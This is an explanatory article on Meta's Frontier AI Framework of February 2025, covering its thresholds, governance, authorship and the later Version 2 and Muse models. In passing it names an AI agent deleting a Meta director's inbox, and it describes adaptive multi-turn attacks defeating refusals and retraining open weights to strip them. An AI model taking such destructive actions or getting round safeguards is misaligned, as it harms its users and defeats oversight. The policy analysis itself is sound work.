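# Who wrote and owns Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

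## What does the Framework commit Meta to, and why was it published in February 2025?

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama family of AI models, published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. The Framework is a voluntary company policy for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Meta (2025) names six catastrophic outcomes (large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harms) that someone might cause with such a model. The rest of the policy describes how Meta will test its models for that danger, and when it will withhold a model or stop building it. Meta handles other kinds of harm through its wider internal governance.

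The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of documents of this type. Under such a commitment, if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the company takes a step it chose in advance. The report lists Meta's document as version 1.1, although Meta called it the first iteration. Meta issued a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as Version 2 in April 2026, and its change log also records the February 2025 text as the initial version.

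### The promise made in Seoul

Meta had promised to publish such a document the previous spring. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Meta among the sixteen. The others include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

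In the pledge, published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also promised to explain how it chose those thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe what it would do on reaching one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company would neither develop nor deploy the model. Signatories were to show their compliance by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

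That summit opened in Paris a week after Meta published the Framework. The Midas Project, a group that tracks the Seoul commitments, gave 10 February 2025 as the due date in a release distributed by EIN Presswire (2025). *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta's newsroom post accompanying the Framework, presents it as following from the commitment made in Seoul. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum at publication, expected several more companies to follow within days for the same reason. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that four new signatories, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined the Seoul commitments.

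Despite the deadline, four of the original sixteen (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) still appear without a framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published that month.

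Under the Seoul text, signatories could define their thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. The text therefore does not explain why Meta chose a method that few of its peers share.

### Working backwards from catastrophe

Most companies name a dangerous capability and tighten their precautions once a model has it. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says capability thresholds are the most common type for biosafety because developers can measure a capability more easily than a risk. Meta instead starts with a disaster and works back to the steps that would lead to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) distinguish Meta on this basis from the other developers they compare in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. METR nonetheless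 counts Meta among the nine companies with capability thresholds. That classification has some merit, since Meta's testers look for capabilities first and turn to scenarios afterwards.

Meta defends the approach by arguing that capabilities change quickly while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same. It adds that the same capability can be used for good or bad ends, so judging risk by the presence of a capability alone may overstate it.

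An outcome enters the Framework only if it meets four criteria:

- **Plausible.** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one step on that path that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring the outcome about, at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill, using existing tools.
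- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The damage is felt at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

These criteria exclude harms that build up slowly and that society can partly repair, as well as harms for which nobody has yet devised a test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, credit Meta with stating its criteria, which most companies do not do, but note that it never explains why the excluded categories fail them. For instance, the 2025 text omits the loss of human control over an AI system, which Meta added in Version 2.

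Six outcomes met the criteria. Three concern cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in to a company network protected according to best practice; the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them; and widespread economic damage from long-running fraud at scale. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons: the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill; the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, among highly skilled groups; and the development of biological weapons with new properties. Meta stressed that the list did not describe what its models could do at the time.

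Each outcome comes with one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to carry out an essential part of the path to the catastrophe. Meta tests only an essential part because the whole path may involve money, materials, laboratories and luck, none of which a software test can reproduce. Meta reasons that if the model cannot enable an attacker to complete that part, the attacker cannot cause the catastrophe. Meta publishes outlines of the scenarios but withholds the detailed steps for security.

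### "Uniquely enable" and the three thresholds

The most serious finding Meta can make about a model is that it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which the Framework defines as meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A model can avoid this finding either because it is too weak for the task or because another model can also do it. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, found it unclear how to read "uniquely" in the second case.

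Meta infers that if a model does not uniquely enable the essential step, it cannot be used to reach the catastrophe, because the step remains a barrier. This is true if the model is too weak to enable the step. But if another model already enables it, the barrier is gone, and the finding shows only that Meta's model did not remove it.

Below this level, Meta uses three thresholds to sort models by uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools they already have.

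| Threshold | What Meta finds | Consequence | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release plan |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable a scenario | Do not release; add safeguards until the risk is moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |

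"Do not release" is therefore provisional, because a model can leave the high threshold once Meta judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. For anything below critical, Meta also weighs the expected benefits. The promise to stop development is firmer. Stelling and colleagues described it as a clear commitment and scored it 50%, which only three of the other eleven companies matched and none exceeded. They did not score it higher partly because "uniquely enable" makes the promise depend on what other tools can already do.

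Read strictly, the table has no row for a model that enables a scenario which a rival's model also enables. Such a model exceeds the description of "high" but isn't unique enough for "critical". In practice it might well be rated "moderate", because Meta measures uplift by comparing people using the new model with a control group that may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If an existing model already gives the same help, the measured uplift falls towards zero. Stein-Perlman noticed this at publication and concluded that Meta could deploy a dangerous model as long as a similarly dangerous one was already available.

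In Version 2, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard with "substantially contribute to", which is easier for a model to meet. It also softened the consequences, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### One model, followed through the procedure

Suppose Meta is training a hypothetical model, Model X, and the danger in question is the first cyber outcome, an automated break-in to a well-protected company network. The steps in this example come from the Framework.

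Before training, staff write down what they expect Model X to be able to do and choose comparable models from Meta and other companies as a reference class. If they expect Model X to go well beyond the current frontier, they also hold a structured threat modelling exercise at this point, often in workshops with outside specialists, to work out how different attackers might use the model.

The first tests come at an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Meta calls them an absence validation test because they are meant to establish that the model lacks the necessary skills. For this outcome the skill is autonomous cyber operations, and Meta's example is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (contests in which security specialists break into purpose-built systems) at a professional level. If Model X can't do this, training continues and the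 testers keep monitoring it.

If it passes, Meta has to find out whether the model could carry out the scenario itself, without human help, and either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for the service. The model would have to get into a fully patched network, find the sensitive data, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and take the data out. The testers give Model X the kind of software tools a real attacker would add. They may also consider what the attack would cost and what other obstacles an attacker would face.

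Model X succeeds, and nothing else on the market can do the same, so Meta concludes that it would uniquely enable the scenario and pauses development. Staff first apply whatever safeguards they can, aiming for a moderate level of risk. They then run a new threat modelling exercise to see whether any other barriers would prevent the model from enabling the catastrophe. If they find any, Meta adds these to the Framework as new threat scenarios and tests the model again. If they find none, development stays paused until someone develops adequate safeguards.

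The third step can loosen the restrictions on a model whose abilities haven't changed. For example, the experts might object that the test network had no security staff watching it, whereas a real company's defenders would notice the intrusion and shut it down. If Meta adds a scenario in which the attacker has to evade live defenders, and Model X fails it, the Framework allows the model to move to the high threshold in the new version. Meta then has to withhold Model X from release but no longer has to stop development, so training can resume. If later safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, Meta could release it.

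This is sensible in principle, because a further barrier may still prevent the catastrophe, and a policy that ignored it would halt harmless work. But Model X can still perform the original break-in. The move to "high" makes sense only if Meta no longer regards that scenario as potentially sufficient for the catastrophe, and the scenario already describes nearly the whole catastrophic outcome. It is hard to tell in advance which further barriers would be real and which would merely be convenient. People inside Meta make that decision. One outside check is the signatories' promise in the Seoul text to publicly announce changes in their approach and give their reasons.

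### Which models the Framework covers

All of this applies only to frontier AI, which the Framework defines in two ways. The scope section covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, the same phrase the Seoul commitments use. The appendix defines frontier AI as only those models that "exceed" those capabilities.

If a Meta model matches the best from OpenAI or Google but does not surpass them, it goes through the whole procedure under the scope section. Under the appendix, however, it is not frontier AI and none of the thresholds apply to it, which would leave Meta covering fewer models than it promised to cover in Seoul. This gap may matter little for the critical threshold, since a model with an equal elsewhere will seldom be indispensable to an attacker. It could matter more when people can use the equal model only through its maker's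 filters, while Meta's is an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. The two models would then not be equally useful to an attacker, even if they had the same test scores.

The change log of Version 2 suggests which wording Meta took to be the definition. It quotes the old definition as models that "exceed" the most advanced, and replaces it with criteria based on dangerous capabilities and the amount of computation used in training. This is evidence of how Meta read its text in April 2026, but it does not establish how staff applied it in 2025.

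### Why there are no numbers

The Framework does not state a score at which a model becomes "high" or "critical". Meta explains in two footnotes that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to supply definitive measures of uplift, and that no fixed set of figures could show that a model performs well enough across the relevant capabilities. The Framework gives no figure for "significant uplift", though its scenarios include an occasional quantity, such as software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find in the second cyber scenario.

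Meta is typical in this respect. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. Some firms did commit to figures. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That measures how bad an outcome is, which is easier than measuring how much a model contributed to it. Magic, a smaller developer, tried to measure the model's contribution. One of the tests that Jackson and colleagues quote from its policy is whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. Such a figure may be hard to verify, but outsiders can check a decision against it. Meta relies instead on deliberation among experts, including outside ones where it sees fit, and its senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift.

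## Who drafted the Framework, who spoke for it, and who decides under it?

Neither the Framework nor the newsroom post that introduced it names an author. Meta uses "we" throughout the policy, including for the people who model the threats, run the tests and stop development. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, holds a plain-text copy that credits no individual. The archivists left out the preliminary pages, where a company might thank contributors, so that copy alone cannot show whether the original credits anyone.

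The newsroom post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, ends without a signature. Longterm Wiki's *Meta Approach to Frontier AI* preserves a copy of the post's header, which shows two dates (3 February and 14 July 2025) and the label "Meta". The label links to a category of newsroom articles, so it isn't a corporate byline. By contrast, the cover of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an April 2026 account of how the company tested a later model, lists two teams as authors, along with a contact person and her email address.

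Somebody with a background in offensive security probably helped with the Framework's cyber scenarios, and somebody who knows laboratory work probably helped with the biological ones. Meta says its threat modelling draws on its own experts and on discussions with governments and outside specialists. In its newsroom post, Meta calls open-sourcing AI "essential for cementing America's position" as a leader in technology, which sounds more like the work of policy or communications staff. These attributions are inferred from style and subject matter, and at best they identify departments.

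### Rob Sherman and the policy staff

The obvious guess at a name is Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president for policy and deputy chief privacy officer. The main evidence is Stackforce's *Rob Sherman*, a recruitment site's copy of his career profile. In it, Sherman writes that he led the "policy architecture" for Meta's open-source Llama models and established "a responsible release framework that became a reference point for the industry". He also says he represented Meta at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, for which Meta had promised to have its policy ready.

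The profile doesn't support reading "responsible release framework" as the Framework itself. Sherman never names the document. He mentions safety benchmarks, release protocols and a grant programme for developers, but not catastrophic outcomes, threat scenarios or the Seoul commitments. Meta had been releasing Llama models with safety guidance since 2023, and his description fits that work at least as well. The page is also unreliable on details. Stackforce gives his job title as "CEO" at the top, and the site's own AI wrote part of the summary.

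Other descriptions of Sherman fit a broad role in AI policy but are no more specific. ITIF's *Rob Sherman*, a biography on the Washington technology think tank's site, says he joined the company in 2012 and has helped develop its approach to responsible AI, both internally and in public policy. North Capital Forum's *Doing it Right*, a conference listing, advertises a conversation with him about Llama, open-source development and "voluntary governance frameworks". The organisers do not mention the Framework, though it is one of these. Sherman is therefore on record as a public advocate of the policy's general approach, but whether he drafted the document or presented it in Paris is undocumented.

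His title suggests that he is deputy to Erin Egan, the chief privacy officer for policy. Her official Meta biography, *Erin Egan*, describes her as the head of the company's global public policy team for privacy and data. She also works with outside experts on legislation about data use, including AI. That would give her a reason to be interested in the Framework, but her biography does not mention it.

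Joel Kaplan became Meta's chief global affairs officer in January 2025, a month before Meta published the Framework. His office handles relations with governments, so a document written to meet a promise to them would ordinarily pass through it. His involvement is a guess based on his position, however. Meta's newsroom post does not mention him, and nothing else on the record connects him to the text.

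Ayaz Minhas, an AI policy manager, is less senior but has a job that matches the subject much more closely. Minhas leads Meta's policy work on risk assessments for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *Ayaz Minhas*, a speaker biography for a conference in June 2026. The 2025 Framework covers exactly these risk domains. Minhas also advises product teams on frontier risks and evaluations, and is a lawyer by training. The biography does not mention the Framework or give a start date for this work, so it does not establish whether Minhas had this role when Meta was drafting the Framework.

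The earlier work of Sherman's staff is better documented. In *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, Bryant interviewed Kevin Bankston, a civil liberties lawyer who joined the company in 2019 as AI policy director, founded its AI policy team and worked for Sherman. Bankston said the team wrote decision-making principles, which it called pillars, and helped clarify how the company reviewed its products. Product teams could bring their harder AI questions to the policy staff. He also helped lead a separate Responsible AI organisation on the product side. He credited Sherman with "a lot of authority" inside Meta and with giving him the resources to build the team.

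This is a friendly account by a former subordinate, but Bankston had returned to civil society by then and said he did not always agree with Meta's choices. His account matters because Meta presents the Framework as building on processes that had guided its releases "over the years". If Sherman's staff helped design those processes, they probably contributed to the document that extended them. Bankston can't confirm this because he left after four years, before the Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave Meta a deadline for writing such a policy.

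### How Meta approves a release under the Framework

The Framework gives as little detail about who decides as about who wrote it. Meta describes a "centralized review process" that keeps senior decision-makers involved during a model's development and gives them different tasks at different points.

Suppose a new Llama model gives amateurs some help with making a known chemical weapon, and the testers disagree about whether the help is significant. If it is, the model falls into the "do not release" category. Staff first assemble a risk assessment, which may involve engineers, product managers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff, as well as outside experts where Meta thinks it appropriate. Numerous experts then discuss how much the model helps, and "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment.

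If staff find that the uplift is significant, they add safeguards and assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The relevant research or product teams review this second assessment, joined "as needed" by a multidisciplinary group. A "leadership team" then asks for more tests or information, requires more safeguards or improvements, or approves the model for release.

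Meta does not say whether the leadership team and the senior-level decision-makers are the same people. If they are, one group decides how dangerous the model is and then whether to release it, and a group that wants to release it has a reason to find the uplift insignificant. If they are different people, the group that judges the danger can check the group that decides on release, at least until staff add safeguards and the leadership team considers the residual risk.

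The phrase "as needed" has a similar effect. Only reviewers from the research and product teams are certain to take part in the residual-risk stage, and in many cases they will be the people who built the model. Lawyers or biosecurity specialists might attend every review or very few. Meta doesn't specify when they must be called in or who decides that they are needed.

It is also unclear who can stop development, the most serious decision in the policy. An outsider could not name the job title of the person responsible. The leadership team's three options all concern release, and none is an outright refusal. The power to refuse or halt appears in the table of thresholds, which again gives it only to "we". The Framework also uses "we" for whoever can add new threat scenarios, which can let a paused project resume.

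There is no published list of the leadership team's members, and knowing who ran Meta's AI groups in February 2025 helps only a little in identifying them. Joelle Pineau had directed the research division, known as FAIR, since 2023. Fortune (2025) reported in April that she was leaving and described her as the face of Meta's open approach to building AI. Llama came from a separate generative AI group under Ahmad Al-Dahle. Either of them would have been a natural member of a leadership team deciding on a Llama release. So would the executives responsible for products, legal affairs or policy, since Meta involves "company leaders from multiple disciplines" in its risk assessments. However, holding a senior post at the time is not evidence of having sat on the team.

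It is also risky to read later job titles back into the 2025 text. Meta had no chief AI officer when it published the Framework. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, created the post at the end of June 2025, when he brought the company's AI work together in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that he gave the job to Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI.

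### Version 2 gives the decisions to two officers

Meta published Version 2 on 8 April 2026. In the post announcing it, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta describes the new text as strengthening "how we make deployment decisions". That description is fair on the question of who decides, because Meta replaced the anonymous groups of 2025 with two offices, a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk.

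| Task | Framework, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how risky the model is | Senior-level decision-makers approve the finding on uplift | The Chief AI Officer and the Director assign the threshold |
| Approve its release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director in one section; the approval of the Chief AI Officer in another |
| Run the risk assessments | Staff from several disciplines | The Director is responsible |
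| Update the policy | "We" | The Director is responsible |

The last row also bears on authorship. Version 2 makes a specific officer answerable for future revisions, a duty no office had in 2025, so anyone who objects to a revision will know which officer is responsible even if Meta still publishes the text unsigned.

The second row is ambiguous because, read separately, two sections of the Framework conflict on whether the Director can approve a deployment without the Chief AI Officer. In the section on decisions, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director determines whether to request more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model for deployment. In the section on accountability, deployment follows consultation with relevant teams and takes place "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

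The two passages can be reconciled in at least two ways, but Meta doesn't specify which it intended. Perhaps either officer can send a model back for more work, while only the Chief AI Officer can approve it. The section on decisions refers readers to the section on accountability, which is some reason to think the stricter wording governs. Or perhaps the Chief AI Officer approves deployments in general and leaves particular cases to the Director.

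On either reading, neither passage requires the Director's consent, so the Chief AI Officer can apparently approve a model that the Director would have held back. The Director has the most influence earlier, when the two officers together assign the risk threshold. They do this before any safeguards are in place, and the threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. But Meta sets out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and controls the staff, money and computing power available for the Director's work, though Version 2 requires the Chief AI Officer to make these resources sufficient.

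The arrangement gives one officer both commercial and safety responsibilities. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that Zuckerberg had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for Superintelligence Labs. The officer with the final say on the risks of the lab's models therefore also has a large stake in releasing them. Senior people with a stake in the product may well have made these decisions in 2025 too, but outsiders can now see the conflict.

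Under Version 2, the two officers work within a wider system of supervision. Meta describes a "lines of defense" model, a common scheme in corporate risk management in which the teams doing the work are the first to answer for its risks and separate staff then check them. New launches across the company go through a mandatory risk review, and an internal governance function periodically examines how Meta manages risk. The board of directors has a general duty to oversee product and regulatory compliance, but it does not vote on individual models under Version 2, and Meta does not commit the two officers to tell the board when a model reaches a high or critical threshold.

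When Meta published Version 2, it already had a whistleblower policy and was still developing a specific protocol for employees to report breaches of the new text and dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Staff will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. Every report will go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. An employee who believes that the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous release would therefore be complaining partly to that officer. This is less of a problem because the employee can stay anonymous and the Director also receives the report, but reports will not go to the board or to anyone outside Meta.

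### Who holds the two posts

Wang was Chief AI Officer on the day Version 2 appeared. Kahn identified him by that title in his report on Muse Spark, which Meta unveiled the same day. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* still described Superintelligence Labs as the unit Meta had built around Wang.

The Director of Alignment and Risk is harder to identify. Summer Yue was the most likely holder in April 2026, because she was the contact person on the Muse Spark report and Version 2 makes the Director responsible for such reports. According to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, an online encyclopedia entry, she is a director at Superintelligence Labs and previously led safety and standards work at Scale AI, Wang's old company. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* is about the lab's "director of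 alignment", a similar title. None of these sources gives Yue the exact title in Version 2. It is plausible that she held the post, but confirming it would take a statement from Meta.

The Muse Spark report is the first public record of the two officers acting in their roles. Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model in its Meta AI assistant. The report identifies the Chief AI Officer and the Director as the "key decision-makers" on the risk thresholds and describes regular coordination with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Meta disclosed much less about any decision under the 2025 text. However, the report does not state which of the two officers authorised the deployment, so the ambiguity over approval remains.

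Three months later, Meta disclosed less about governance in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July. The report covers a more capable model that Meta also offered to outside developers. Meta could not rule out that this model, without safeguards, was high risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology. Yet the governance section shrank to a single paragraph that refers to the policy's "oversight and decision-making processes" and no longer mentions either officer. Meta had promised in Version 2 that these reports would detail the internal process that recommended a model for deployment, and the July paragraph hardly does so. The contact person changed from Yue to Nathaniel Li, which could reflect a change of Director or just a different person answering the email.

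In October Meta also let go of employees it had hired four months earlier from Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, as Gold reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the split to clashing work styles and told Gold that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The article doesn't connect the Virtue AI staff with the assessments that Version 2 requires, so the departures don't show that Meta left the Director short of people.

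## How did the Framework fit Meta's strategy of releasing Llama openly?

When Meta published the Framework, it had been releasing Llama's weights for two years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept the weights of their best models private and sold access. Those rivals earned more, but Llama gave Meta influence over the AI ecosystem, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Free models also put Meta's competitors under financial pressure, as Time observed, and won the company many fans in the software world.

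Mark Zuckerberg argued for this strategy in 2024, in remarks quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He expected competition to stay so close that opening any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". He also argued that open models would be safer because, if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. This is plausible for software flaws, because a defender with more computing power may find and patch a flaw first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since extra computing power does little for people already exposed to a pathogen.

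Many people in AI safety rejected the argument. They blamed open models for harms such as deepfakes and, according to Time, warned of worse to come. A Meta policy containing the words "Do not release" was therefore notable. The Center for AI Policy called it "a refreshing concession" after the company's long public campaign for open-source AI, but noted that, after Meta's commitments in Seoul, publishing the policy was not entirely the company's choice.

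### Release as the default

Much of Meta's newsroom post about the Framework defends open release. Meta argues that open models give people free use of otherwise expensive technology, so more of them can compete and build things, which benefits the economy. It also says the United States will stay competitive with other countries if it takes a "balanced approach to risk assessment that encourages innovation".

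Chinese companies can also download American open-weight models, which is a problem for the argument about American leadership. Meta seems to see their use of its models as a form of leadership. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that in October 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work, expected developers in China to use the company's newest open model and welcomed the prospect.

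In the Framework itself, Meta relies more on transparency. Anyone who has the weights can study how a model works and test what it can do, and Meta expects to learn from those tests. This is an advantage because outside researchers don't need Meta's permission to run an experiment. But most of the testing happens after release, too late for a worrying result to undo Meta's decision about that model, though it can improve the decision about the next one. A limited release to trusted partners, which the Framework also allows, would provide some of the same scrutiny earlier.

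The Framework's rules also favour release. At the moderate threshold the instruction is "Release", and Meta says it intends "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the Framework's processes. For any model below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks, though it concedes that nobody can measure either precisely.

Benefits alone aren't enough for Meta to release a high-risk model, but they can influence which safeguards it chooses. Meta says it wants to deal with significant risks without "eliminating the benefits we hoped to deliver in the first place". If free access to the weights is one of those benefits, a safeguard that keeps the weights private would eliminate it.

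### Safeguards after the download

The Framework lists four examples of safeguards: fine-tuning; misuse filtering with response protocols; sanctions screening and geogating (blocking access by location); and staged release. They work best when Meta runs the model on its own computers and outsiders can only send it requests.

A misuse filter checks a model's inputs and outputs, but someone who runs Llama on their own machine can leave the filter out. Location blocks can stop a person in a sanctioned country from downloading the model from Meta, but not from getting a copy from someone else. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and lets Meta stop if an early stage goes badly, but Meta can no longer withhold the model once its weights are public.

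Fine-tuning, further training that can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, is different because it changes the weights, so its effects go wherever the model goes. But a user who has the weights can train the model again and weaken or remove the refusals, and Meta cannot recall the copies if this happens. Even Thinking Machines Lab, which favours openness, describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

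Meta says it designs its evaluations around the planned form of release and checks whether the risk will stay within the thresholds under that plan. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk inside a Meta product and high risk as a download. If applied strictly, the Framework could require Meta to keep a model's weights private but still let it offer the model to the public. However, the Framework describes testing a model with software tools an attacker might add, but doesn't mention retraining it to remove its refusals, which is the more obvious test for a model that anyone can modify.

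Meta also acknowledges that it cannot properly monitor an open-weight model after release. The Framework lists "more advanced methods for performing post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as one of three areas for further research. This gap matters more than its place near the end of the document suggests, because Meta planned to judge its safeguards and revise the Framework by observing models in use. Meta can observe how people use its own assistant, but it sees little of what they do with a model on their own computers.

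### Llama 4 and Zuckerberg's caution

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after the Framework. It is unclear whether staff applied the new procedure to it. The open release is consistent with either a moderate rating or a decision that Llama 4 fell outside the policy. The Framework's narrower definition of frontier AI would exclude a model that did not surpass its rivals, and Llama 4 was a disappointment. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, call the release "disastrous" and say it drove Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's whole AI organisation.

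At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg published a blog post on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves individuals. He wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Engadget noted that he still expected to open some of the company's work. But he now gave safety as a reason to hold some models back, although a year earlier he had presented open release as the safer course.

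### Muse Spark stays on Meta's servers

The change reached Meta's products on 8 April 2026, when the company released Muse Spark, the first model from Superintelligence Labs. Meta kept the weights private and used the model to run its Meta AI assistant. Zuckerberg promised new open-source models in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Two days before the release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Wang planned to keep some of the largest models proprietary.

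The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, contains the ratings, which Meta made under Version 2:

| Risk | Before safeguards | As deployed in Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | No separate rating in the summary | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | No separate rating in the summary | Moderate or lower |

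Meta gave Muse Spark the high rating as a precaution, because the model did well enough in the tests that Meta could not rule out it contributing substantially to a chemical or biological threat scenario. Meta then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods. The deployed system refused 98.0% of dangerous requests in one biology test and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents.

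Two of those three safeguards work only while Meta hosts the model. They matter because refusals can fail. In a broader test of requests that break Meta's content rules, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time when Muse Spark ran without its surrounding protections. That figure isn't specific to weapons, but it shows why Meta would want to detect users who repeatedly try to get past refusals.

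Meta also didn't test for malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed users would not have the weights. It postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future deployment required one. The "moderate or lower" rating therefore applies to Muse Spark inside Meta AI and can't be assumed to apply to a downloadable copy.

In the report, Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on difficult real-world steps towards a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats and 50.0 on biological threats, while the strongest open model scored 53.3 and 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Under the 2025 way of measuring uplift, a freely available model with similar scores would have been an argument for rating Muse Spark moderate, and so for releasing it. Under Version 2, Meta rated Muse Spark high despite the open competitor.

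### Open weights return

On 10 August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan reported. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*. In its opening, he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. This is close to his 2024 argument. He also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

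Meta did not extend the promise to every model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights. In October it launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model, and kept it closed. A few days later, on 15 October, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, concluded that this was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which had lowered its score by about one point on a general index of model performance.

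The release of Muse Spark Open is a harder test of Meta's safeguards than the release of Muse Spark was. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 posed high risk without safeguards, and it then released the weights of what was probably the next version. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the thresholds for release under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", but does not explain how that policy relates to Version 2.

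The model card, which Lambert quotes, says the additional training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". It also recommends that people who deploy the model add guardrails. An attacker has no reason to follow that advice, though a legitimate business may. In its announcement, Meta reports strong safeguards but gives no results from attempts to remove them through further training, and promises a full evaluation report later.

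The licence is a weaker form of control. It requires users to accept a policy on permitted uses. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month also need a separate agreement, a requirement that protects Meta's business but does nothing about weapons. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

### Safety or commercial advantage

Meta's leaders have given both reasons for keeping models closed. In October, according to Kitson, Wang told Bloomberg that security and performance are the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. The Muse Spark ratings show that the safety concern had some basis in test results, but not that it was the deciding reason for withholding the weights. In the report's summary, Meta uses the ratings to justify launching the model in Meta AI, not to explain why it withheld the weights.

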